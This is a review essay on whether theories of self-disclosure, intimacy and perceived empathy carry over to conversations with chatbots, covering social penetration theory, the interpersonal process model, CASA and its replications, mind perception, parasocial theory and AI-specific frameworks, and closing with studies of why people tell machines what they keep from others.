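# Do theories of human communication apply to conversations with AI? Self-disclosure, intimacy and perceived empathy

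## How people grow close by talking, and what it would mean for AI to fit the theory

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information, thoughts or feelings. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied it for more than half a century, largely because it seems to be how acquaintances ordinarily become friends. Their theories explain when people open up, why the listener's reply matters, and how the exchange produces a feeling of closeness. They developed these theories with human listeners in mind. People now also confide in chatbots, and researchers have begun to ask how much of the theories still holds when one party is a machine.

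Disclosure varies in breadth, the range of topics a person covers, and in depth, how private the material is. A colleague may chat about films, football and the commute without revealing anything private, while a stranger on a train may talk only about her divorce. Researchers often measure depth by sorting remarks into a few ordered levels. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used four in a test of language models, the systems behind current chatbots: public facts, preferences, personal meaning and emotional vulnerability. Its sample remarks, written by a language model, stay close to one topic, a career in design, but become much more private. At the shallowest level, the speaker mentions some sketches for a new device. At a deeper level, the speaker wants a creative director's job but cannot tell whether the attraction is the spotlight or the control. At the deepest,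 the speaker admits feeling "like a fraud waiting to be exposed".

### Social penetration theory

In 1973 the social psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory, which describes how relationships deepen. They compared a person to an onion, according to the textbook chapter *Social Penetration Theory of Irwin Altman & Dalmas Taylor*. Biographical facts and tastes make up the outer layers, and values, self-image, unresolved conflicts and strong emotions lie near the core. Two people become close as each reveals deeper layers to the other, across more areas of life. Progress is quick at the surface and slower further in. When the communication researcher Arthur VanLear analysed conversations in developing relationships, 65 percent of the talk was about public matters and only 2 percent disclosed anything intimate. When a relationship weakens, the process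 tends to reverse, and people stop talking about intimate matters well before they stop making small talk.

Before opening up further, a person weighs the expected rewards (company, sympathy, advice) against the possible costs (ridicule, gossip, a quarrel), and goes ahead if the rewards seem to outweigh the costs. Altman and Taylor took this reasoning from social exchange theory, along with two standards for judging the outcome. The comparison level is what past relationships have taught someone to expect, and it determines whether they are satisfied. The comparison level of alternatives is the best outcome currently available elsewhere, and it determines whether they stay. Someone with few friends and low expectations may therefore find a fairly shallow relationship both satisfying and hard to leave.

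Altman and Taylor also held that disclosure follows a norm of reciprocity, especially early in a relationship: when one person opens up, the other tends to respond with roughly equal depth. Why people do this is less clear, and the textbook chapter offers several possible explanations. A disclosure may make the discloser seem trustworthy, make openness look appealing, or leave the listener feeling obliged to disclose something in return. Between two people, it seldom matters which explanation is right, because they all lead to the same behaviour. They may not do so with a chatbot, because it is hard to feel obliged to something that gave up nothing by disclosing.

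In an early study, *Self-disclosure in isolated groups*, Taylor, Wheeler and Altman observed navy recruits under different conditions of social isolation, and their results generally supported the theory's hypotheses. Later critics objected that the theory describes relationships as moving forward too neatly. A McGraw Hill textbook page reports Daniel Canary and colleagues' view that disclosure becomes somewhat less important once a relationship is established. It adds that Altman himself came to consider openness together with the wish for privacy. The theory is probably most reliable as an account of how acquaintance begins.

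Collins and Miller's (1994) meta-analysis, *Self-disclosure and liking*, found three statistically significant links between disclosure and liking. People who disclose intimately tend to be better liked than people who disclose less. People also disclose more to those they already like, and they come to like someone as a result of having disclosed to them. The third effect is the most relevant to chatbots because it does not obviously require the listener to reveal anything.

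### The interpersonal process model of intimacy

Social penetration theory has a good deal to say about what people reveal and rather less about what the listener does with it. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver put the listener's response at the centre of the model they published in 1988. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, set out its steps:

1. The speaker discloses something personal, in words and perhaps also through gaze, posture or touch.
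2. The listener replies, by disclosing something in turn, by showing emotion, or by other behaviour.
3. The speaker interprets the reply. It counts as responsive if the speaker feels understood (the listener has grasped the facts and the feelings), validated (the listener accepts and values the speaker) and cared for (the listener shows affection and concern).
4. The speaker feels intimacy, and over many such exchanges forms a general sense of how close the relationship is.

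Reis and Shaver gave more weight to the third step, perceived responsiveness, which is the speaker's sense of how well the listener has responded, than to the first two. A listener may try hard and still leave the speaker feeling misunderstood, in which case little intimacy follows.

Laurenceau and colleagues tested the model with diaries. After every social interaction of ten minutes or more, students filled in a short form, rating on five-point scales how much they and their partner had disclosed, how responsive the partner had seemed and how close they had felt. The first study followed 69 students for a week. The second followed 89 students for two weeks and covered 3,955 one-to-one interactions. In both studies, the student's own disclosure and the partner's disclosure each independently predicted closeness. Perceived responsiveness accounted for part of the effect. In the second study,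 adding it to the statistical model reduced the standardized coefficient for the student's own disclosure from .31 to .22 and the coefficient for the partner's disclosure from .40 to .32.

Feeling understood, validated and cared for accounted for somewhat less than a third of the link between disclosing and feeling close. In the first study, which measured responsiveness only by asking whether the student had felt accepted, accounting for it barely reduced the link (.49 to .47). Better measurement might raise the share further, or talking may itself create some of the closeness. Disclosing emotions predicted closeness (coefficient .37), but disclosing facts did not (−.01). All of these numbers come from students rating both sides of their own conversations in one sitting. A student who already felt close to a friend may have remembered the friend as more responsive, and a diary cannot rule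 that out.

### Producing closeness in the laboratory

An experiment can do better if researchers can create closeness between people. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) introduced a way to do this, now called the Fast Friends Procedure. Two strangers receive three sets of slips, each slip with a question or a small task. They take turns reading a slip aloud, and both answer it. They spend 15 minutes on each set, and each set is more personal than the last. The questions progress from whom they would invite to dinner to when they last cried in front of someone. Pairs in the comparison group spent the same 45 minutes making small talk about topics such as how they celebrated Halloween or whether they preferred digital watches.

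Afterwards each student rated the relationship. On one measure, the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, students see seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees, with one circle in each pair labelled for the student and the other for the partner, and pick the pair that best describes the relationship. Aron and colleagues averaged this rating with answers to two direct questions about closeness. In the first study, with 50 pairs of students, the mean was 4.06 out of 7 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large.

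In the follow-up studies, it made no significant overall difference whether partners agreed on important attitudes, expected to like each other, or were told to get close. The content of the conversation was what counted, but it combined several elements. Partners following the slips answer questions about themselves, name things they like about each other, and make statements beginning with "we". The original comparison therefore cannot separate the effects of disclosure, reciprocity and compliments. A chatbot could do some of these things much more easily than others.

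To put the 4.06 in context, the average choice on the circles scale alone was 3.82 across the three studies, while similar students rated the closest relationship in their lives at 4.65 on average. About 30 percent of those students rated that relationship lower than the average participant rated a stranger after less than an hour together. Aron and colleagues cautioned that students may use the scale differently in an experiment than for an old friend, and that the procedure was meant to produce a temporary feeling. They thought it unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment. Seven weeks after one of the studies, 57 percent of the pairs that could be followed up had talked again at least once, but there was no control group to show how many classmates would have done so anyway.

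### Empathy and perceived empathy

Much of the research on chatbots is about empathy rather than responsiveness. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, distinguish three components of empathy. Experience sharing is feeling some of what another person feels. Perspective taking is working out what they think or feel. Empathic concern, or compassion, is an emotional response to their trouble together with a motive to relieve it. The paper argues that an AI system cannot share a feeling or have a genuine motive to help, because it lacks emotional experience. It doesn't make this objection to perspective taking, which at least resembles inference.

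Perceived empathy is how empathic a reply seems to its recipient or to an onlooker, regardless of what the replier feels. Wenger and colleagues measured it by asking, among other things, whether a reply made people feel comforted, cared for and validated. Two of those three words come from Reis and Shaver's definition of responsiveness. The human theory therefore does not rule chatbots out from the start. If intimacy depends on how the speaker interprets the reply, a reply with no feeling behind it could in principle create intimacy. This may be less likely than it seems, though, because the speaker's beliefs about the listener also affect that interpretation.

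### An example: the missed promotion

Suppose Dana has just learned that a promotion she expected has gone to a colleague, and she tells her friend Ruth.

In Altman and Taylor's account, Dana first weighs the benefits and risks of telling Ruth. Ruth might be kind and have useful advice, but she might also think less of Dana or mention it to someone at the office. Dana starts with just the news. Ruth takes it well, so Dana grows more optimistic about confiding in her and says something more personal, that she has begun to wonder whether she is any good at her work. Ruth responds with a story about a job she lost in her twenties and never talks about. They have now confided in each other to a roughly equal degree. Next week they may add breadth by moving on to other topics, such as money or Dana's marriage.

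Reis and Shaver's model focuses on a different moment, when Dana interprets Ruth's reply. Dana has voiced a feeling as well as a fact, which is the kind of disclosure that was associated with closeness in the diaries. Ruth says, "They should have told you to your face." Dana may hear that Ruth understands what hurt (how she was told, more than the salary), thinks she deserved better, and is angry on her behalf. Then she feels closer to Ruth. Or she may hear the same words as impatience to get on to practical matters, and not feel closer.

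If Dana types the same words to a chatbot, she weighs different risks before she starts. The chatbot won't repeat what she said to her manager at lunch, and she may not worry about its opinion of her, but a company may keep the transcript. She also loses some possible rewards, since Ruth might know of a job elsewhere and recommend her. Her standards for judging the conversation change too. She may expect little of a machine and so be pleasantly surprised, and at two in the morning she may have nobody else to talk to.

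A chatbot can reply with Ruth's sentence, or a better one, but it has no lost job of its own to tell Dana about. It can invent one, talk about itself in some other way, or disclose nothing in return. Studies of people give little guidance on which of these would serve Dana best.

How Dana interprets the reply is the most delicate step. She can feel understood if it shows a grasp of her situation. Feeling validated by the chatbot is harder because it has only her side of the story, whereas Ruth has known her for years and could have judged otherwise. Feeling cared for is harder still if Dana believes the chatbot can't feel concern. Any intimacy she does feel with it may also be one-sided, whereas Ruth may come away feeling closer to Dana, remember the conversation in a month, and one day need the same from her.

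### Three ways a theory can carry over

The claim that a theory of human communication applies to AI can therefore mean three different things, and a study may support one without providing evidence for or against the others.

The same effect may appear, so that Dana picks circles that overlap more after a personal conversation with the chatbot than after small talk with it, as students did with each other. This claim is the easiest to test and the one researchers can test most often, but the doubt about how people use the scale with strangers is stronger when one of the circles stands for a program.

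If Dana feels closer to a chatbot after telling it about her disappointment, the mechanism may or may not be the one Reis and Shaver described. She may feel closer because she felt understood, validated and cared for. Putting the disappointment into words may have been a relief, whatever the reply. Or she may have applied the habits of human conversation to a computer without thinking about it, which is one well-known explanation of how people treat machines. An experimenter can begin to separate these explanations by varying the reply to the same disclosure, or by varying what Dana believes about the source of the same reply. Equal closeness scores for a chatbot and a person would not show that the mechanism is the same, because Dana might feel less cared for by the chatbot but safer from judgement. If she feels less close to the chatbot because she feels less cared for, the effect is smaller,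 but Reis and Shaver's mechanism is still working as they described.

Feeling close to a chatbot may or may not have the same consequences as feeling close to a person. Closeness between people usually comes with help, loyalty, shared history and someone who notices when Dana goes quiet, none of which a rating at the end of a session captures. Aron and colleagues doubted that 45 minutes could create these things even between two students who would see each other in class the next week. To find out whether they develop with a chatbot, researchers would need to measure Dana's relationship with it, and Dana's other relationships, repeatedly over weeks or months, and include a comparison group of people who never had the conversations.

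## Why human theories might apply to machines, and the rival accounts

The best-known reason to expect Dana to treat a chatbot much as she treats Ruth comes from experiments with machines that could barely hold a conversation. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others at Stanford University reran the experiments behind well-established findings about how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people, and repeatedly got similar results. They claimed that people apply social rules to computers that show social cues, even when they know these are machines, and called this "computers are social actors" (CASA). If they are right, theories of disclosure and intimacy should apply to chatbots with little change. Other researchers think that people's beliefs about machines affect how they respond, that a chatbot is closer to a television presenter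 than to a friend, or that it needs a theory of its own.

### Politeness to a computer

The standard example is an experiment on politeness. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third person who asks how she did. Nass and colleagues tested whether people would also give the kinder answer to a computer that asked about its own performance. Heyselaar (2023) describes the full procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

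Thirty Stanford undergraduates each took a short lesson on a desktop computer. It displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and students rated how much they already knew about each topic. Students believed that the computer was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order. After a 12-question test, the computer marked the same eight answers correct for every student and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as friendly, competent and fair. Ten students gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

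Students who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 among those who answered on the other computer. Their answers also varied less from student to student, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The effect appeared even though the researchers had removed almost everything that might suggest a person. The computer had no face or voice, its text referred to "this computer" and never to "I", and it expressed no emotions. The students used computers every day, and participants in these studies denied that they had been polite. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported the same pattern in a second study, with 30 participants and a computer that spoke.

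Dozens of similar experiments followed. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) reviews many of them. People preferred computers that flattered them. They rated a computer more favourably when the experimenter had described it as their teammate. They thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and one with a male voice knew more about computers. Moon applied the method to self-disclosure, using a computer that revealed things about itself before it asked personal questions.

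In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested whether people prefer a computer whose personality resembles their own, as they tend to with other people. The 48 participants responded to dominant and submissive computers much as the human theory predicts. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* reports a similar finding for language models. A model acted out either the participant's own personality profile or its exact inverse. Participants felt more affiliation with the matching version and wrote to it in more positive language, although they knew it was an AI.

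These experiments mostly compare one machine with another. Nobody in the politeness study evaluated a human teacher, so the results cannot show whether students were as polite to the computer as they would have been to a person. The personality experiments have the same limitation. The experiments support the claim that an effect found between people also appears with machines, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether it is equally strong.

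### Why people might do this without meaning to

Nass and Moon attributed the results to mindlessness. People carry around social scripts, mental models of how a familiar encounter goes, such as ordering a drink at a bar. A few cues are enough to trigger a script. Someone answering a computer's question about its own performance starts following the script for answering a person and overlooks the evidence that nobody is there to be offended. Nass and Moon argued that neither anthropomorphism, in the sense of a sincere belief that the computer has human qualities, nor a deliberate choice to act socially could explain the results.

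Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary argument in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. For almost all of human history, anything that spoke or gave praise was a person, so the brain did not evolve a separate way of responding to machines that do these things. They concluded that the response is automatic and universal, so age, knowledge and experience with computers should make no difference.

Gambino and colleagues limit the claim to machines that meet two conditions. The machine must display enough social cues, though nobody has specified how many are enough. It must also seem to be the source of the message, rather than a channel for someone else's, as a telephone is. A modern chatbot appears to meet both conditions far more easily than a 1990s desktop did.

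If a chatbot replies to Dana's disappointment with warm words, she should respond as she would if Ruth had said them. What Dana knows about machines, and whether she believes the chatbot can care, should hardly matter.

Westerman, Edwards and colleagues (2020) argued in *I-It, I-Thou, I-Robot* that, because people tend to respond to technologies as they do to other people, researchers should study AI using theories of interpersonal communication and of how people communicate through computers. They expected this work to improve the understanding of conversation between humans as well. The tendency is a sensible reason to test the theories, but weak evidence that they hold. Politeness is a quick reaction to a single question, whereas intimacy, in Reis and Shaver's model, develops over many exchanges, so beliefs about the listener have many chances to affect it.

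An early experiment suggested that they do intervene. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), asked 130 students to imagine that their plane had crashed in the desert and to discuss which of 12 salvaged items mattered most for survival. All received typed replies from the same set of scripts, but half believed the replies came from a computer program and half believed they came from a student next door.

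Students who believed they were talking to a person wrote longer comments than those who believed they were talking to a program, averaging 34.9 words against 27.9. They also made over four times as many remarks that had to do with the relationship (11.9 against 2.8). These included compliments, questions to the partner, attempts to influence the partner, concessions, hostile remarks and small self-disclosures, such as being a vegetarian. From the transcripts alone, two coders correctly guessed 78.7 percent of the time whether a student believed the partner was a person or a program. Yet the students rated the "person" and the "program" as equally expert.

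CASA has trouble explaining this result, since the cues were the same and only the students' belief about their partner differed. The students still made some social effort with the program (2.8), so they did not treat it as a mere tool. But most of their social effort, which is the subject of theories of closeness, went to a partner they thought was human.

### Thirty years later

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The effect did not recur. Answers averaged 5.7 both on the same computer and on the other one, and they varied about equally in the two groups. The sample gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so a small politeness effect could still exist, but one as large as the original is very unlikely under these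 conditions.

Heyselaar concluded that CASA may hold only for "emergent" technology, which people have not yet got used to. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that commented on their performance was a novelty. On this view, people respond socially to chatbots now but may stop doing so within a generation.

Other explanations are possible. Participants used to cloud computing may have assumed that the first computer could see what they typed on the second, and so have been polite in both rooms. The equipment was also newer, and Heyselaar tested only politeness. Chance may have exaggerated the original difference, which came from two groups of ten, although the voice study is a reason not to dismiss it altogether. A computer stripped of social cues is also a poor substitute for a chatbot. The replication weakens the claim that everyone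 responds socially to machines, automatically and regardless of experience, much more than it weakens the idea that people respond socially to some machines.

The novelty explanation also needs a way to measure novelty. Heyselaar counts a talking navigation system in 2005 and a robot in 2016 as new enough to evoke social responses, but a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as too familiar. It is hard to see why a text chatbot was more familiar in 2003 than a navigation voice in 2005. Researchers who accept the explanation have already used it both to predict social responses and to account for weaker ones. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, published in 2026, predicts that CASA will hold for language models because they are still emerging. *One size fits all?*, from the same year, found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans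 in a task measuring social mindfulness, and suggests that robots may no longer be emergent. Unless researchers decide in advance which technologies count as new, the explanation can fit almost any result.

Gambino and colleagues had proposed a different revision before the replication. Nass and Moon held that people act out of habit and overlook the fact that the computer is a computer. Gambino and colleagues kept the idea of habit but argued that the habits have changed. After years with voice assistants, game characters and chatbots, people have scripts for dealing with machines in particular, and can follow these as mindlessly as any other.

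This would explain why people's responses to machines change with repeated contact. Gambino and colleagues cite children whose social responses to robots declined over time, and smartphone users who came to trust a software assistant over two months. A weakness of the theory is that it fits both examples, even though they point in opposite directions. It predicts that people will develop scripts for machines but not what the scripts will contain, which Gambino and colleagues leave to exploratory research. More surprisingly, it also predicts that habits learned from machines may spread to human conversation, so that someone used to giving a chatbot orders becomes more abrupt with colleagues.

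*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that politeness declines faster in conversations with AI than in conversations between humans. It also cites research that found people were more direct with AI and saved their softening phrases for humans. Either a script for machines or fading novelty would produce this pattern. Comparing newcomers with long-time users could help separate the two explanations. If novelty is responsible, newcomers should at first be about as polite to the AI as to a person.

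Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, revised CASA by separating stronger social cues from weaker ones. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike shape should each be enough to evoke a social response. Language is a weaker cue because its effect depends on how warm or informal it is. Lombard and Xu also expect responsiveness to be sufficient on its own, so a text-only chatbot could still evoke a social response. They bring back anthropomorphism too, allowing that people may treat a machine socially either without thinking or in full awareness of doing so. If conscious beliefs play a part, then what people believe about the machine matters. Ratan, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *CASA renovations*, likewise suggest that anthropomorphism may explain why social cues in a scooter-rental app improved people's attitudes to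 the scooter.

### What kind of mind people think they are talking to

Mind perception theory starts from those beliefs. In 2007 the psychologist Heather Gray and colleagues distinguished two capacities that people attribute to other minds, agency (thinking and acting) and experience (feeling). People can see a chatbot plan a trip or find a flaw in an argument, so they tend to grant it some agency. They have much less reason to think it feels anything.

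If Dana sees the chatbot this way, confiding in it becomes less risky but also less rewarding. Something that feels nothing cannot despise her or be embarrassed for her, so she may find it easier to admit that she doubts her ability. But when it writes that it is sorry to hear her news, she has little reason to take that as evidence of concern.

Dana might find it easier to feel understood by a chatbot than cared for, because understanding mainly requires agency and caring requires experience. Validation is less clear-cut. Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026), in *AI-RP*, cite the idea that people distinguish social actors from objects partly by whether they could have acted otherwise. This matters for validation because a chatbot's approval would mean little if it could not have disapproved.

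People differ a great deal in how much mind they see in the same chatbot. Unlike CASA, the theory predicts that those who attribute more feeling to it will feel more cared for but also worry more about its judgement. Measuring only one of these effects could make a humanlike chatbot look simply better or worse.

One weakness of the prediction that disclosure becomes easier is that it assumes people fear what a listener will feel about them. Dana may be more afraid of what a listener will think, and a capable machine could in principle reach an unflattering and accurate conclusion about her work without feeling anything. Which fear is stronger probably depends on the secret.

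A person who thinks a chatbot feels little may still value its company. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes an emerging model in which companionship with a machine has two dimensions. One is a meaningful exchange that leaves the person feeling inspired, fulfilled or improved, and the other is a sense of being in step with the machine. A person might well have the first with something she believes feels nothing, as people do with books. The kind of intimacy Reis and Shaver describe would be harder to have with such a thing.

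### Bonds with people who cannot answer

Parasocial theory deals with one-sided attachments. In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how audiences come to feel that they know the people on their screens. A presenter looks into the camera, speaks as if to a friend and appears again the next evening. Viewers experience something like a conversation, although the performer controls it and doesn't know them.

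The theory is attractive for studying chatbots because it describes viewers who become attached to a presenter even though they know the presenter cannot see them. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI should therefore not be a great obstacle to bonding with it, and researchers would not have to assume, as Nass and Moon did, that people overlook that they are dealing with a machine.

But if Dana tells a chatbot about the lost promotion, its reply depends on what she said, whereas a newsreader would go on reading the news. Rupprechter and colleagues call this the interactivity problem. They also point out that a viewer can feel addressed by a presenter for half an hour and never think of the presenter again, yet researchers use the same label for a single parasocial encounter like this and a lasting parasocial relationship. They call this a "jingle problem".

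The disagreement is partly about what "one-sided" means. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) argues that bonds with AI are valid experiences and rejects the description "parasocial mimicry". *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the same kind of bond as one-way and non-reciprocal, even though it forms through direct interaction. The conversation does run in both directions, and a chatbot always replies, while a colleague may not. But as far as anyone can tell, only the person cares about the other. Rupprechter and colleagues reject parasocial theory as an account of the conversation but still use Horton and Wohl's idea of an illusion of mutuality to describe the relationship.

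This objection is serious when parasocial theory is used to explain closeness. The theory doesn't cover how well a reply fits what someone has just disclosed, because a broadcast contains no such replies. If people feel closer to a chatbot when its answers are more understanding, that supports Reis and Shaver's mechanism, and parasocial theory could not have predicted it. The theory is more useful for understanding the consequences of feeling close. A fan's attachment can be sincere, comforting and long-lasting even though the presenter will never do anything for her in particular.

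### Frameworks made for AI

Two frameworks from 2026 try not to rely on a single borrowed theory. The psychologists Ryan Boyd and David Markowitz proposed the machine-integrated relational adaptation (MIRA) model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Psychology of Human Connection*. In this model, AI can act as a partner in conversation and as a mediator that shapes conversations between people. Dana might confide in a chatbot or ask it to draft a message to Ruth, and either could affect their friendship.

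The model has four central principles: linguistic reciprocity, psychological proximity, interpersonal trust, and the question of whether AI replaces or enhances human relationships. The first is the most distinctive. Communication accommodation theory describes how people in conversation tend to adapt their ways of speaking to each other. *Talking Past the Machine* explains that, in the model, an AI that mirrors a user's language simulates this adjustment and so produces a feeling of closeness and trust with no mental state behind it. MIRA's version of reciprocity concerns the style of the language and, unlike reciprocity in social penetration theory, requires no disclosure from the machine.

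This leads to the testable prediction that a chatbot that adopts Dana's vocabulary and rhythm should make her feel closer to it than one that expresses the same content in a neutral style, even if neither discloses anything. The experiments with models that acted out the participant's own personality fit this prediction. They also fit the older idea that people like those who resemble them, so they don't show which explanation is right.

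According to *Synthetic Resonance* (2026), MIRA also predicts that such smooth adaptation may distort what people expect of relationships and make them less tolerant of how variable other humans are. Ruth is sometimes tired, distracted or in a bad mood, and this might start to bother Dana more. Gambino and colleagues also expected an effect on human relationships, but through habits of speech rather than expectations. *Synthetic Resonance* criticises MIRA for explaining only the user's psychological responses and not what kind of system a person and an AI form together. The user's responses are probably the right place to look, though, for the narrower question of whether human theories still hold.

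The AI relationship process framework of Rupprechter and colleagues covers companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots used socially. In this framework, the chatbot's characteristics shape how the user perceives it, those perceptions guide how the user communicates with it, and that communication produces attachment or companionship.

The second link combines CASA with the views of its critics. Humanlike cues evoke automatic social responses, while the user's knowledge that she is talking to a machine affects how she interprets those cues. The two processes operate at the same time and can conflict. Rupprechter and colleagues compare the experience to virtual reality, in which someone can feel the height of a crane while knowing she is in no danger. Perception may also alternate during a conversation, as it does with an optical illusion, so that Dana feels understood one moment and remembers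 the next that she is typing to a machine.

They also draw on a threshold model by the psychologist Jim Blascovich, in which social influence depends jointly on how humanlike something's behavior is and on whether people believe a real person is behind it. A cartoon cat can easily influence people if they think a human controls it. When people know they are talking to an AI, it has to behave more like a human to influence them, but a sufficiently humanlike chatbot can still do so.

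The third link is the framework's main addition. Rupprechter and colleagues want researchers to rely less on asking people how a conversation felt and more on examining what they do in it, using chat histories and usage logs. They propose to measure the breadth and depth of communication, as Altman and Taylor did for people, along with its frequency and quality. Quality means whether the user addresses the chatbot as a tool, in machine talk such as "Summarize the article", or as a partner, in social talk such as saying please, using a name and ending with thanks.

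The framework predicts that attachment will depend on this behaviour, and that frequent use alone will not make people attached. Someone who gives a chatbot fifty curt instructions a day should remain unattached, while someone who has a few emotional conversations with it may become attached. CASA does not distinguish between these users. However, politeness is an ambiguous measure, because close friends also stop saying please and thank you. A user who becomes less polite could have stopped seeing the chatbot as a partner, or could simply feel more relaxed with it.

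Having two routes also makes the framework hard to refute. If people know a chatbot is a machine, the automatic route can explain a warm response to it, and their knowledge can explain a cold one. Predicting the response would require specifying which route dominates, for whom and at what point in a conversation, but so far the framework is mostly limited to the claim that both matter.

### Predictions to compare with the evidence

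The table shows what each account predicts when people know their partner is an AI, and what it predicts as they keep using the AI. Some entries are inferences, because Horton and Wohl were writing about broadcasting and mind perception theory doesn't specify how perceptions change over time.

| Account | When people know that the partner is an AI | Over time |
|---|---|---|
| CASA | They respond much as they would to a person, if the AI shows enough social cues | Experience with machines makes no difference |
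| Heyselaar's novelty account | They respond socially while the technology is new | The response fades as the technology becomes familiar |
| Scripts for machines | They follow habits learned from other machines, which may differ from those for people | The habits become more specific to AI, and may be warmer or cooler |
| Mind perception | They fear judgement less, but expressions of care count for less | The response changes if they come to attribute more or less feeling to the AI |
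| Parasocial theory | They can become attached anyway, as viewers do to a presenter | Attachment can grow with exposure, but only on the user's side |
| MIRA | They feel closer to an AI that mirrors their language | AI may replace or enhance human relationships, and may reduce tolerance for human variability |
| AI relationship process | Automatic responses and awareness of the machine operate together | Attachment grows with rewarding social talk, and weakens with frustration or disappointment |

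## Why people tell machines things they keep from other people

In social penetration theory, people weigh rewards against costs, and talking to a machine most obviously changes the costs. A chatbot can't quarrel with Dana over what she admits or feel weighed down by her troubles. She may also feel less fear of negative evaluation, the worry that the listener will think badly of her. Researchers have studied this cost more than any other.

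The idea that people tell machines more than they tell other people is older than chatbots. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a 1996 meta-analysis in which people disclosed more on computer questionnaires than by traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. But a questionnaire offers little reward for opening up, because it doesn't respond to their answers. A machine that responds like an attentive listener might offer more, but it might also make people feel judged again.

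### Believing that nobody is watching

Gratch and colleagues tested this with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who interviewed people about their mental health. She began with easy questions, such as where they were from, went on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished by asking what they were most proud of. She nodded, smiled and expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and others that she was controlled by someone in another room who could see and hear them. Whatever participants were told, a person chose her responses in some sessions and software chose them in others.

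Participants who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation (16.5 versus 18.6) and made less effort to present themselves favourably. The means and standard errors imply a difference in fear of about 0.4 standard deviations, although the paper reports 0.75. Whether a person was really in control made no significant difference to either measure, even though the automated version made more mistakes and participants found it harder to use.

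These were participants' own reports of how they felt. In the journal version of the study, observers also rated participants who thought the interviewer was automated as more willing to disclose. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* called their disclosures more honest and open.

The experiment supports the idea that belief about the listener matters, but it did not include a face-to-face conversation with a person. Participants in the "human" condition believed that a stranger was watching them through a screen, and one complained, "I don't even know these people." Dana might be more comfortable with a machine than with a hidden observer and still prefer Ruth to both. The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 participants, mostly for wrongly answering a question about what controlled the interviewer. Excluding them makes sense in a test of belief,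 but the people left in the two groups may have differed in ways other than belief.

People may tell a machine more than they would write on an anonymous form, which suggests that its advantage isn't only that it doesn't judge. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested this with members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The soldiers answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress on their official health assessment, which could affect their careers, again on an anonymised form, and again in a conversation with a virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form.

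Lucas and colleagues attribute the interviewer's advantage over the anonymised form to rapport, which in Altman and Taylor's terms is a reward. This fits the idea that people weigh the rewards of disclosure against its drawbacks, but the evidence is thin. The analysis included only 24 soldiers, and in a second, larger sample the difference between the interviewer and the form was not statistically significant. The interviewer also worded the questions slightly differently from the form. And because the soldiers filled in the form first, they may have reported more to the interviewer only because they had had longer to think.

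People with the most to fear from other people should benefit most from talking to a machine. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang, 2010) concluded that socially anxious people can disclose more to virtual humans than to human interviewers. In three marketing experiments reported in *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact* (Zhou and Li, 2024), people were more willing to interact with a chatbot than with a human agent because they worried less about the impression they were making. The effect was stronger for people who were more self-conscious in public and when the conversation involved sensitive information. These experiments measured willingness to interact, though, and people can be willing to start a conversation without revealing much.

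### What people gain from telling a chatbot

In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment on what people gain from disclosing to a chatbot. Ho wrote in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* that existing theory gave no clear answer. Disclosing to a chatbot might help less than disclosing to a person if people feel that it can't understand them, more if they fear its judgement less, or just as much if they respond to it as they would to a person, as CASA predicts.

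Participants chatted online about either their emotions or facts. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person, but a person working with the researchers wrote all the replies. This kept the quality of the conversations similar, so the experiment tested only the effect of participants' beliefs.

Emotional disclosure brought more benefits than factual disclosure, much as it predicted more closeness in the students' diaries. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the emotional, relational and psychological benefits to the 98 participants did not differ significantly between disclosing to what they thought was a chatbot and disclosing to what they thought was a person.

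Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so this result can't show that talking to one is as good as talking to a person, though it is often read that way. A real chatbot in 2018 would probably have given much worse replies. Today's models write far better ones, which makes the result more relevant now than when Ho and colleagues published it, but it still concerns what people believe about their partner, not what the partner can do.

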